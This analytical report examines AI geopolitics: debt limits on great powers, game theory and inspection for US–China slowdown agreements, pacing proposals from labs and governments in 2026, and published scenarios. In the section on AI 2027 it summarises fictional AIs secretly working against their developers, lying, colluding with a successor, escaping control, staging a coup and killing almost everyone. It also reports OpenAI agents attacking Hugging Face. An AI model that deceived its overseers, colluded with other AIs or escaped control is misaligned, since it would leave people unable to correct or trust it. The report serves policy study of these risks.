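Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to invaders. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 and made its existing fleet obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, while a new state pension competed for the same money. After two world wars, debt helped force Britain to give up its empire. They think a great power can have any two of technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to pay for all three. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

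The economist Andrew Watt objects that the essay confuses money with real resources. Debt cannot crush a country that borrows in its own currency the way it can crush one that owes foreign currency. After 1945 Britain needed dollars it could not print, whereas the United States borrows in dollars. The harder limit is the supply of workers, electricity and equipment, which data centres may take away from defence and everything else. Furman's figures for other private investment in the United States are consistent with a small effect of this kind so far.

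American companies and their investors pay for most of the AI build-out, so a crash would hit them before it hit the federal budget. China relies more on state banks and debt, which exposes its government more directly.

The debt argument is strongest if AI adds little to economic growth. The leaders could then be left with large debts and a technology that gave them less power than they had paid for. If AI greatly increased growth, tax revenue would rise and it would be easier to choose between spending on technology, defence and welfare. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, says the only constraints on the AI races are financial and physical. An intelligence explosion lasting a year or two would probably be over before debt could stop it, so physical constraints such as chips and electricity would matter more. Middle powers supply some of those, but they have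 no comparable influence over American or Chinese public finances.

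## Agreements to slow down or set limits

Governments could agree to slow AI development rather than wait for debt or a chip shortage to slow it. Pacing means slowing or staging development without stopping it, while a pause temporarily stops at least the most advanced work. Rival governments have agreed to limit dangerous weapons before, usually after years of negotiation.

### When rivals prefer a limit to a race

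Rivals will usually keep to a limit only if each fears a danger that would hurt even the winner of the race, expects no decisive gain from cheating, and can detect the other's cheating in time to respond. The table compares two games in which each country either keeps an agreed limit or secretly breaks it. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
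|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limit | 3 each | 3 each |
| One cheats | 4 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2.5 for the cheat, 0.5 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, which is also Root's simplest game, a country always does better by cheating, so both countries race and get 1 instead of 3. The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, a country prefers to keep the limit as long as it expects the other to keep it too, and races only out of distrust.

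Inspections can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheating country early enough for the other to start racing too, which leaves both with 1. The cheating country then gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the limit. The honest country averages 0.5. In this example, if the chance of detection is above one in three, a country does better by keeping the limit as long as the other country keeps it.

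Better inspections also reduce how much countries need to trust each other to keep an agreement. If inspections have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, a country should keep the limit only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to keep it. If the chance of detection is 80%, that threshold falls to 12.5%.

A larger prize for cheating means that inspectors must catch a larger share of cheats. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than 78%. A government that believes a breakthrough would bring a decisive strategic advantage will therefore demand much stricter inspections than one that expects rivals to copy any breakthrough. Fear of a shared danger can partly replace inspections, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

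Some researchers in both countries share this fear. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose minimum safeguards for AI that does AI research. The team includes people from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as from Western institutes. But governments would have to sign any treaty, and they may rate the danger much lower than these researchers do.

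### What inspectors could check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. They make verification a central part of it because the parties do not trust each other. Some of what such an agreement would limit is much easier to check than the rest:

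| What to limit | What outsiders could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Output of the few factories that make them | Smuggle chips, or use those sold before the agreement |
| Data centres | Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Large training runs | Records of what the chips did, if inspectors can visit | Split up a run, or label it as work for customers |
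| Better algorithms | Very little without access to code and staff | Keep them in a few secret files |
| AI research done by AI | Logs of the agents' work, if the company provides them | Run the agents on chips that also serve customers |

Limits on compute are the easiest to enforce, but they become less effective as software improves. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months if they ran at 40% of their peak speed. A site with that much computing power would draw about 67 megawatts if it were as efficient as Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which would make it hard to hide. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software halves the compute needed every four and a half months. After 18 months at that rate, 2,000 chips drawing about 4 megawatts could train an equally capable model in the same time, and they would fit in an ordinary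 warehouse.

An agreement would therefore have to lower its threshold repeatedly or limit the research that produces better algorithms, which is much harder to observe. Some advocates of pacing prefer a cap on the compute that each company may use for AI research. Inspectors could at least measure compute use, but they would still have to distinguish research from customer services running on the same chips.

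Inspectors who work inside a company can learn much more than those outside. Amodei wants every frontier company to give external evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as banks do for some supervisors. He considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that such evaluators can detect a large change in the pace of research but cannot measure it precisely.

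The United States and China would be very unlikely to give each other's inspectors that kind of access, because the inspectors could also learn how to copy the technology. The two governments might instead accept inspectors from a third country, or devices that report only whether a group of chips has exceeded its limit. They would first have to develop and test the devices, and each would suspect the other of tampering with them.

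### Less time to notice and respond

Fast progress makes every kind of inspection less useful. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project. If the project needs a year to gain a worthwhile lead, they have a 72% chance of finding it first. If it needs only three months, their chance falls to 27%, which is too low to discourage cheating in the prisoner's dilemma above. If governments also need two months to agree on a response, the chance of finding the project early enough falls to 65% for the one-year project and 10% for the three-month project.

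Two months would be quick for arms control. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, and did not leave the treaty until 2019. During an intelligence explosion, governments could not spend five years arguing over evidence. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as a breach and what happens after one, and to have inspectors in place before the fast progress began.

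Faster progress also increases the reward for a short period of cheating. But it can make the shared danger more obvious, and several of the year's proposals followed a summer of alarming incidents.

### Proposals from the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including chief executives and chief scientists. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

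The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that these developers do not ask for a pause. They also do not name a speed limit, an event that would trigger a slowdown, or anything their own employers must do.

Fortune (2026) suggests that the cautious wording may reflect how much power Washington already had over the companies. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government could therefore hold back individual models, but it had no way to set a common pace for all the companies, let alone foreign ones.

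People inside the AI companies grew more worried after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the incident. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to slow down together. Competition law may make this difficult, since it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, which is one reason Amodei wants the government's help.

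Amodei's September plan has three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The laws would also impose a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and allow the government to pace frontier AI development.

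The most specific part is the speed limit, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly stronger model. During that period, the company could not use the model to improve later ones. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version immediately. It will also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

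These measures would probably delay progress by less than the length of the wait, because research continues during it with the older model. If a new model would double the pace of research, two months of work with the old one would achieve as much as one month with the new one, so a two-month wait would delay progress by only about a month per generation of models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much each measure would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges and assume the waiting period applies to every improvement until the milestone arrives.

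| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, and still welcomes the 14-day wait as practice for longer waits.

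The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is much less patient. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes six more generations of Claude before the most dangerous point, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days, even if research stopped completely during every wait.

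### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). They also announced new channels for consultation, but specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how useful these would be.

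Officials then prepared for separate talks on AI. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the talks to begin by defining basic terms, such as "frontier model". Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

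The September summit in Washington produced the most definite results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's official list of the outcomes, places AI seventh. The two countries agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

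According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House's fact sheet matches China's list on the dialogue and the incident channel. But the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's list uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither side promised to limit chips, training or research.

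An incident channel could be useful even if the two countries agreed to no limits on AI. If a swarm of runaway American AI agents attacked Chinese networks, Washington could explain that it had not ordered the attack and share what it knew about stopping it. The explanation would only help if Beijing believed it, which would be more likely if the two sides had already used the channel for smaller incidents.

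The two governments' accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November are harder to reconcile. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but no agreement on AI.

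The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails". It also reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

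Bessent's statement is reasonable evidence that the leaders discussed military AI and did not openly disagree, but weaker evidence that they made a commitment, because China's record does not mention one. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a promise covering all military decisions would go much further. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that someone switches the system on, and neither government could easily check which the other had chosen.

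The United States also tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports just before the leaders met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the disputes that the meeting left unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the truce.

Chinese interest in the most extreme risks extends beyond scientists. In 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published an article on an intelligence explosion. The article does not commit the government to anything, but it shows that the idea can appear in the party's own publications. Both governments now have some reason to fear the same danger, though they have done very little to make cheating on an agreement less rewarding or easier to detect.

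### Declarations by other governments

Countries outside the leading two have made broader promises with even less power to enforce them. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

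Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). No country has to respond to the appeal. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor would have to pursue it.

Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. No other government had joined when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced it on 30 November. But the compact could reach the two governments missing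 from the Paris Call, the United States and China, because both belong to the G20.

Shared reporting and testing could prepare for stricter limits later, because inspectors need common definitions and methods. None of the three initiatives yet uses middle powers' strongest leverage, which is withholding chipmaking equipment or market access from a country that refuses limits.

### The case against limits

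The main American fear is losing the lead in AI. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Even the 60- to 90-day waiting period in his own proposal could by itself use up much of an American lead of four to nine months if China did not slow down at all.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead over China could last. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan depends on Washington recognising quickly that negotiations had failed, and China would have an incentive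 to prolong the talks while it caught up.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive says one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the United States and China is that China would keep racing even if the United States slowed down. Fast-following gives his view some support, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American advances to copy if American companies slowed down. But they could keep advancing until they caught up, so a unilateral American slowdown would probably shrink the American lead before it slowed China much.

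A more general objection is that agreements may be weakly enforced. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which it could do partly because the treaty did not provide for inspections. A ban on secret algorithmic research could fail in the same way, and a country that obeyed it would then fall behind.

Governments can reduce the risk of cheating by limiting only what they can check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they could not agree on how to detect cheating. An AI agreement could likewise begin with chips, data centres and very large training runs. Better algorithms could still make those limits less effective, so the agreement would only delay the problem.

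Domestic critics worry instead that the largest companies will use regulation to protect themselves. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Anthropic can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new company can, and an agreement among leading developers to slow down would spare each of them some expensive competition. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests at least that investors did not expect its own limits to cost it much.

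But the waiting period would apply only to models that significantly advance the frontier. It would restrict the leading companies while smaller rivals caught up, which is the opposite of what a monopolist would want. The charge is more plausible for compulsory testing and audits, whose costs fall on every company that reaches the frontier. Congress could reduce that problem by paying for the tests and having an independent agency, instead of the companies, decide how fast the frontier may advance.

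## The published scenarios and what experts expect

Thefts, races, takeovers and treaties would all affect one another, but a model of any one of them leaves out the rest. Scenario writers try to combine them by describing a whole future in chronological order. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025.

AI 2027 was written by five people, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year for AGI. Their median dates were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035 according to the AI Futures Project. The median can fall after the most likely year because the possible dates stretch far into the future.

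### AI 2027 step by step

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent:

1. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise could.
2. In mid-2026, China's leader commits fully to AI and begins to nationalise AI research. The government gathers its best researchers and most of its new chips around DeepCent, which is about six months behind.
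3. In early 2027, a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Chinese spies steal its weights. The US president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.
4. Between March and September 2027, AI takes over first the coding and then the research. Algorithmic progress at OpenBrain reaches 4 times the human pace in March, 10 times in June and 50 times in September. The Pentagon plans attacks on Chinese data centres, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, and Washington ignores China's approaches about arms control.
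5. In the autumn, researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the press. Government officials join the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain when the committee meets. At 25 times the human pace, which OpenBrain reaches in August, two months of work equals more than four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and at 50 times it equals more than eight. This explains why both governments in the story treat a small gap as an emergency.

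In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president not to stop while he is winning. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials and convinces the armed forces that only it can counter China's new weapons. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace in which a jointly designed system replaces them both. People believe this system will look after both countries, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

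The slowdown ending in *AI 2027* starts with a 6–4 vote to slow down rather than continue. Outside experts catch OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, lying, and the company loses its lead when it shuts Agent-4 down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, five times China's. OpenBrain builds models whose reasoning people can read, and it slowly pulls ahead again.

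China's AI has meanwhile escaped its makers' control, and it secretly agrees to betray the Chinese government in return for a share of the resources in space. The United States and China sign a treaty in 2028. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. Countries then join a world government that is obviously under American control.

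The second ending is meant to be the hopeful one, but it leaves 10 to 20 executives and officials in charge of the AI that the economy and the army depend on. The writers think these people might hand their power back to elected institutions or keep it indefinitely. In this ending, clever AIs can also bring down a nuclear-armed government without a war, which Fearon's work on deterrence gives good reason to doubt.

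Turning one ending into the other would require two members of a ten-person committee to change their minds. The future therefore seems to depend on a single meeting, although the slowdown ending also requires considerable technical luck. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The scenario's writers partly agree, calling their own technical assumptions optimistic, and they recommend neither path. In July 2026 Thomas Larsen, another of the five writers, presented a plan for a different course, in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

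The story describes how AI could get past slow institutions. Both governments fear their rival, so they create special economic zones where the usual rules do not apply, and robot factories spread through them. If that is realistic, a race would remove some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adoption, at least for weapons and factories, though hospitals and courts would have less reason to hurry.

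### How the forecast has fared

AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually raises the figure to 75%, largely because seven of them concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company, while AI's contribution to research fell behind the prediction.

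A later update by the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who worked on the original timelines, note that he and Lifland had spent 2025 moving their dates later. Forecasts that change by a year or more within months are a poor basis for deciding exactly when a government must act.

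The political predictions have been less accurate. As far as the AI Futures Project could tell, China had not merged its AI projects or made compute an overriding priority by the summer of 2026. The group was about right on China's lag, predicting six months when it was seven. But it expected OpenBrain's American competitors to be three to nine months behind, and the gap between the top American companies was closer to zero to two months. Its least accurate measurable prediction was how important the public would consider AI, though the group suspects it chose a bad survey to measure this.

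In December, an outside analysis by MIT Technology Review reached a similar verdict, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The analysis found the scenario largely correct on revenue, electricity use, data-centre spending, coding and hacking, but badly wrong on social, economic and regulatory change. Kokotajlo told MIT Technology Review that the core capabilities were ahead of schedule.

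This pattern is unsurprising given the team's method. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight-line trends in compute and test scores, but there is no such trend for predicting whether a government will nationalise its AI companies. The scenario's good record on capabilities is a reason to take its warnings about speed seriously, but it is little evidence of whether China would steal the weights or an American president would refuse a treaty.

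The error about American competitors could change how the scenario unfolds. If several companies are close together, the government has no single leader like OpenBrain to supervise, and a company that shuts down a suspicious model may lose its position in the race within weeks. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) rewrites the story with two American rivals only a month behind the leader.

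### Scenarios that start from other assumptions

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures in which the balance of power depends heavily on how centralised AGI development is. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and everyone else trails behind, as they did after the Soviet collapse. In "Cold War 2", many groups develop AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", several developers are working on AGI when a large malfunction leads the world to stop.

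The third of these futures requires an accident that frightens every major government but leaves them able to cooperate. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026 was far less severe than that and did not halt AGI research.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, focuses more on what Europe should prepare for. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts futures by whether AI research quickly automates itself or progress levels off, and by whether one actor dominates or many compete. It describes five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings.

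In "Plateau", companies run out of good training data and investors lose interest. By late 2026 talk of an arms race has faded, because defence analysts no longer expect AI to give anyone a decisive military edge. In one ending, cheap and modest AI tools spread everywhere and people have time to adapt. In the other, a company makes a late breakthrough in 2027. A competitor matches it within four months and publishes the weights, and hackers remove the safeguards. Ransomware hits shops and city governments. The United States, the EU and China hurriedly pass matching laws against publishing any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

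This second ending is useful because it shows why easy imitation may not make the world safer. Imitation prevents a lasting lead, but it also gives criminals the leader's tools a few months later. The imagined law is flawed, though, because by Kaplan's account most of 2026's Claude models would fall below its threshold.

The first part of "Plateau" has already proved wrong. Spending on data centres has boomed instead of drying up, and METR's assessment of Anthropic points to faster progress. Progress could still plateau later, perhaps if investors stop paying for larger data centres before AI revenue can fund them instead.

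The "Big AI" scenario falls between a plateau in AI progress and an explosion. AI agents become very capable but still need people to supervise them. China falls behind because it lacks hardware, and a series of deepfake scandals leads the United States to restrict open models, which leaves a few companies in control. In the scenario's darker ending, "silicon blackmail", even governments cannot challenge those companies. This ending takes Segal's prediction about the power of AI companies to its extreme, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is evidence against it.

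The table compares the assumptions behind these futures. A dash marks one on which the outcome does not mainly depend.

| Future | Speed of progress | Can rivals keep up? | Who develops the AI? | Do people control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Explosion in 2027 | China stays two to three months behind | One leading company in each country | No, and few notice |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Explosion after a short delay | China catches up, then falls behind | One merged project in each country | In America, but not in China |
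| The New '90s | AGI arrives | No | Centralised, favouring the United States | – |
| Cold War 2 | AGI arrives | Yes, especially China | Many developers | – |
| The Corked Bottle | Halts after an accident | – | Several developers | Not reliably |
| Plateau, bright ending | Levels off | Yes, with open models | Many developers | Yes |
| Plateau, dark ending | Late jump in 2027 | Yes, within four months | Many developers | Yes, including criminals |
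| Big AI | Fast, but people still supervise | China lacks the hardware | A few companies | Yes, mainly those companies |

Speed has only one column in the table, but it also affects the other assumptions. Faster progress makes it harder for followers to keep up, frightens governments into centralising AI development, as the president does in the slowdown ending, and gives developers less time to check whether they still control their models. If progress stays at its late-2026 pace, the futures with many competing developers are more plausible than either ending of *AI 2027*.

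### Planning without knowing which future will come

Some analysts ask how a government should prepare for several scenarios instead of picking one. In *Foreign Affairs*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will AI remain brilliant at some tasks and unreliable at others? Are breakthroughs hard or easy to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to copy others' advances and concentrate on using them?

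The answers affect which policies are worthwhile. If breakthroughs are hard to copy and superintelligence is near, a lead of a few months, and anything that protects it, could be extremely valuable. If breakthroughs are easy to copy and progress levels off, the money spent on protecting a lead would do more good helping factories and hospitals adopt AI. The evidence from 2026 does not settle the first question. It suggests that copying is fairly easy, with Chinese models four to nine months behind, and that China cares most about using AI. All three answers could change, and they could change together if Beijing came to believe that an intelligence explosion was under way.

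CNAS organises the problem by time. *Superpowers and AGI* takes for granted that AGI is imminent or already exists, and divides the contest between the United States and China into four phases. At first both are pursuing AGI. Then one is on the verge of it, then one has it and the other does not, and finally both have it. In each phase AGI could shift power through five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
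- influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control over AI
- political effects that follow from the others

Some policies are useful only in certain phases. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which would be useful only in the third phase. It also recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such intervention would be relevant in the first two phases, when fear of a shift in power could tempt a government into preventive action.

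CNAS acknowledges that the phases might blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a definite moment and outsiders can't see it. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that this is a serious difficulty. CNAS therefore recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. This would help, though the best unreleased models would still be hard for outsiders to observe.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy requires less foresight from a government and aims to leave leaders as many long-term options as possible. The protection it recommends would be worth having in nearly all of the eight worlds and in every CNAS phase. But Rideout gives little help with choices that cannot wait, such as whether to sell advanced chips to China this year. Sullivan and Feldman's questions are more useful for those choices, because answering them requires an official to say which assumption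 the decision depends on.

### What foreign-policy experts expect

The largest published survey on these questions is the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, released on 30 July 2026. More than 350 experts from around the world, in fields including security, law and governance, rated two features of the world in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100.

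The experts were divided over how many actors would be able to build frontier AI. Some 46% expected two or three, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% chose a score near the middle, between 40 and 60, so a government that planned for the average answer would be preparing for a world that few of the experts expect.

Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. "Frontier" could mean the best AI of 2035, which might require enormous data centres, or AI that matches today's best, which dozens of groups could probably build by then. The number of actors at the frontier also depends on whether an actor is a country or a company, since one or two countries are there in 2026 but the United States alone has three such companies.

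The experts largely agreed on the other question, which was how coherent the governance of AI would be. More than 80% gave a score below 50, and the median was 29. More than 70% expected that either a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent.

Their answers about other events suggest that many of them associate order with only a few actors having frontier AI. More than 60% thought that a serious accident, or a government takeover of a leading AI company, would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. Just over half expected the same from a conflict between the United States and China. About 43% expected it from a binding treaty, perhaps because they were thinking of the agreements that limit the number of nuclear powers. More than 65% thought that a major open-source release would spread frontier AI more widely.

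The survey's two main questions did not cover whether AI would speed up its own development, which countries would be at the frontier, how far apart they would be or whether a war was likely. Two experts could both predict three actors in 2035 while one imagined a stable balance and the other a race towards the ending of *AI 2027*. The survey is good evidence that specialists doubt the world will govern AI well, but much weaker evidence about who would gain power from an intelligence explosion.

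Experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Together with the grades for *AI 2027*, these results place the actual pace between what superforecasters and Kokotajlo expected. Skill at forecasting politics evidently does not carry over to forecasting AI, and the reverse may also be true.

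### What exercises and detailed stories can prove

Tabletop exercises provide a different kind of evidence by showing what people choose in a simulated crisis. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants face an acute threat to American national or economic security that is also a sign of larger changes to come. A person playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. In one exercise, the participants most afraid of falling behind China favoured action against its AI progress.

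That result suggests that officials' greatest fears may shape their response as much as the facts of the crisis do. It cannot show how likely the crisis is, because the organisers chose it. Players also know that no one will die if they get it wrong. The 25 exercises behind *AI 2027* are not separate support for its scenario, because the writers used them to build it.

Detailed stories can also mislead, because detail makes a prediction more convincing but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more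 than three times as high, even though its scenario required the same suspension of relations plus an invasion. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

*AI 2027* explains its events in great detail. In its account of the theft of Agent-2, about 25 servers each leak 4% of the model, and the theft takes under two hours. These details make the theft feel almost inevitable, though each is another thing that could be wrong. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance of happening.

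An unlikely scenario can still describe a likely danger, because an outcome is always more probable than any one route to it. China might steal a model in a different way, for example, or people might lose control of AI without any theft. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland argues that vague claims are more likely to be true but that specific ones are worth working out even when each is improbable. Specific claims are also easier to prove wrong. Almost nothing could have disproved a forecast that China would "take AI more seriously", but the AI Futures Project had to admit that its chapter on China in mid-2026 looked like a miss.
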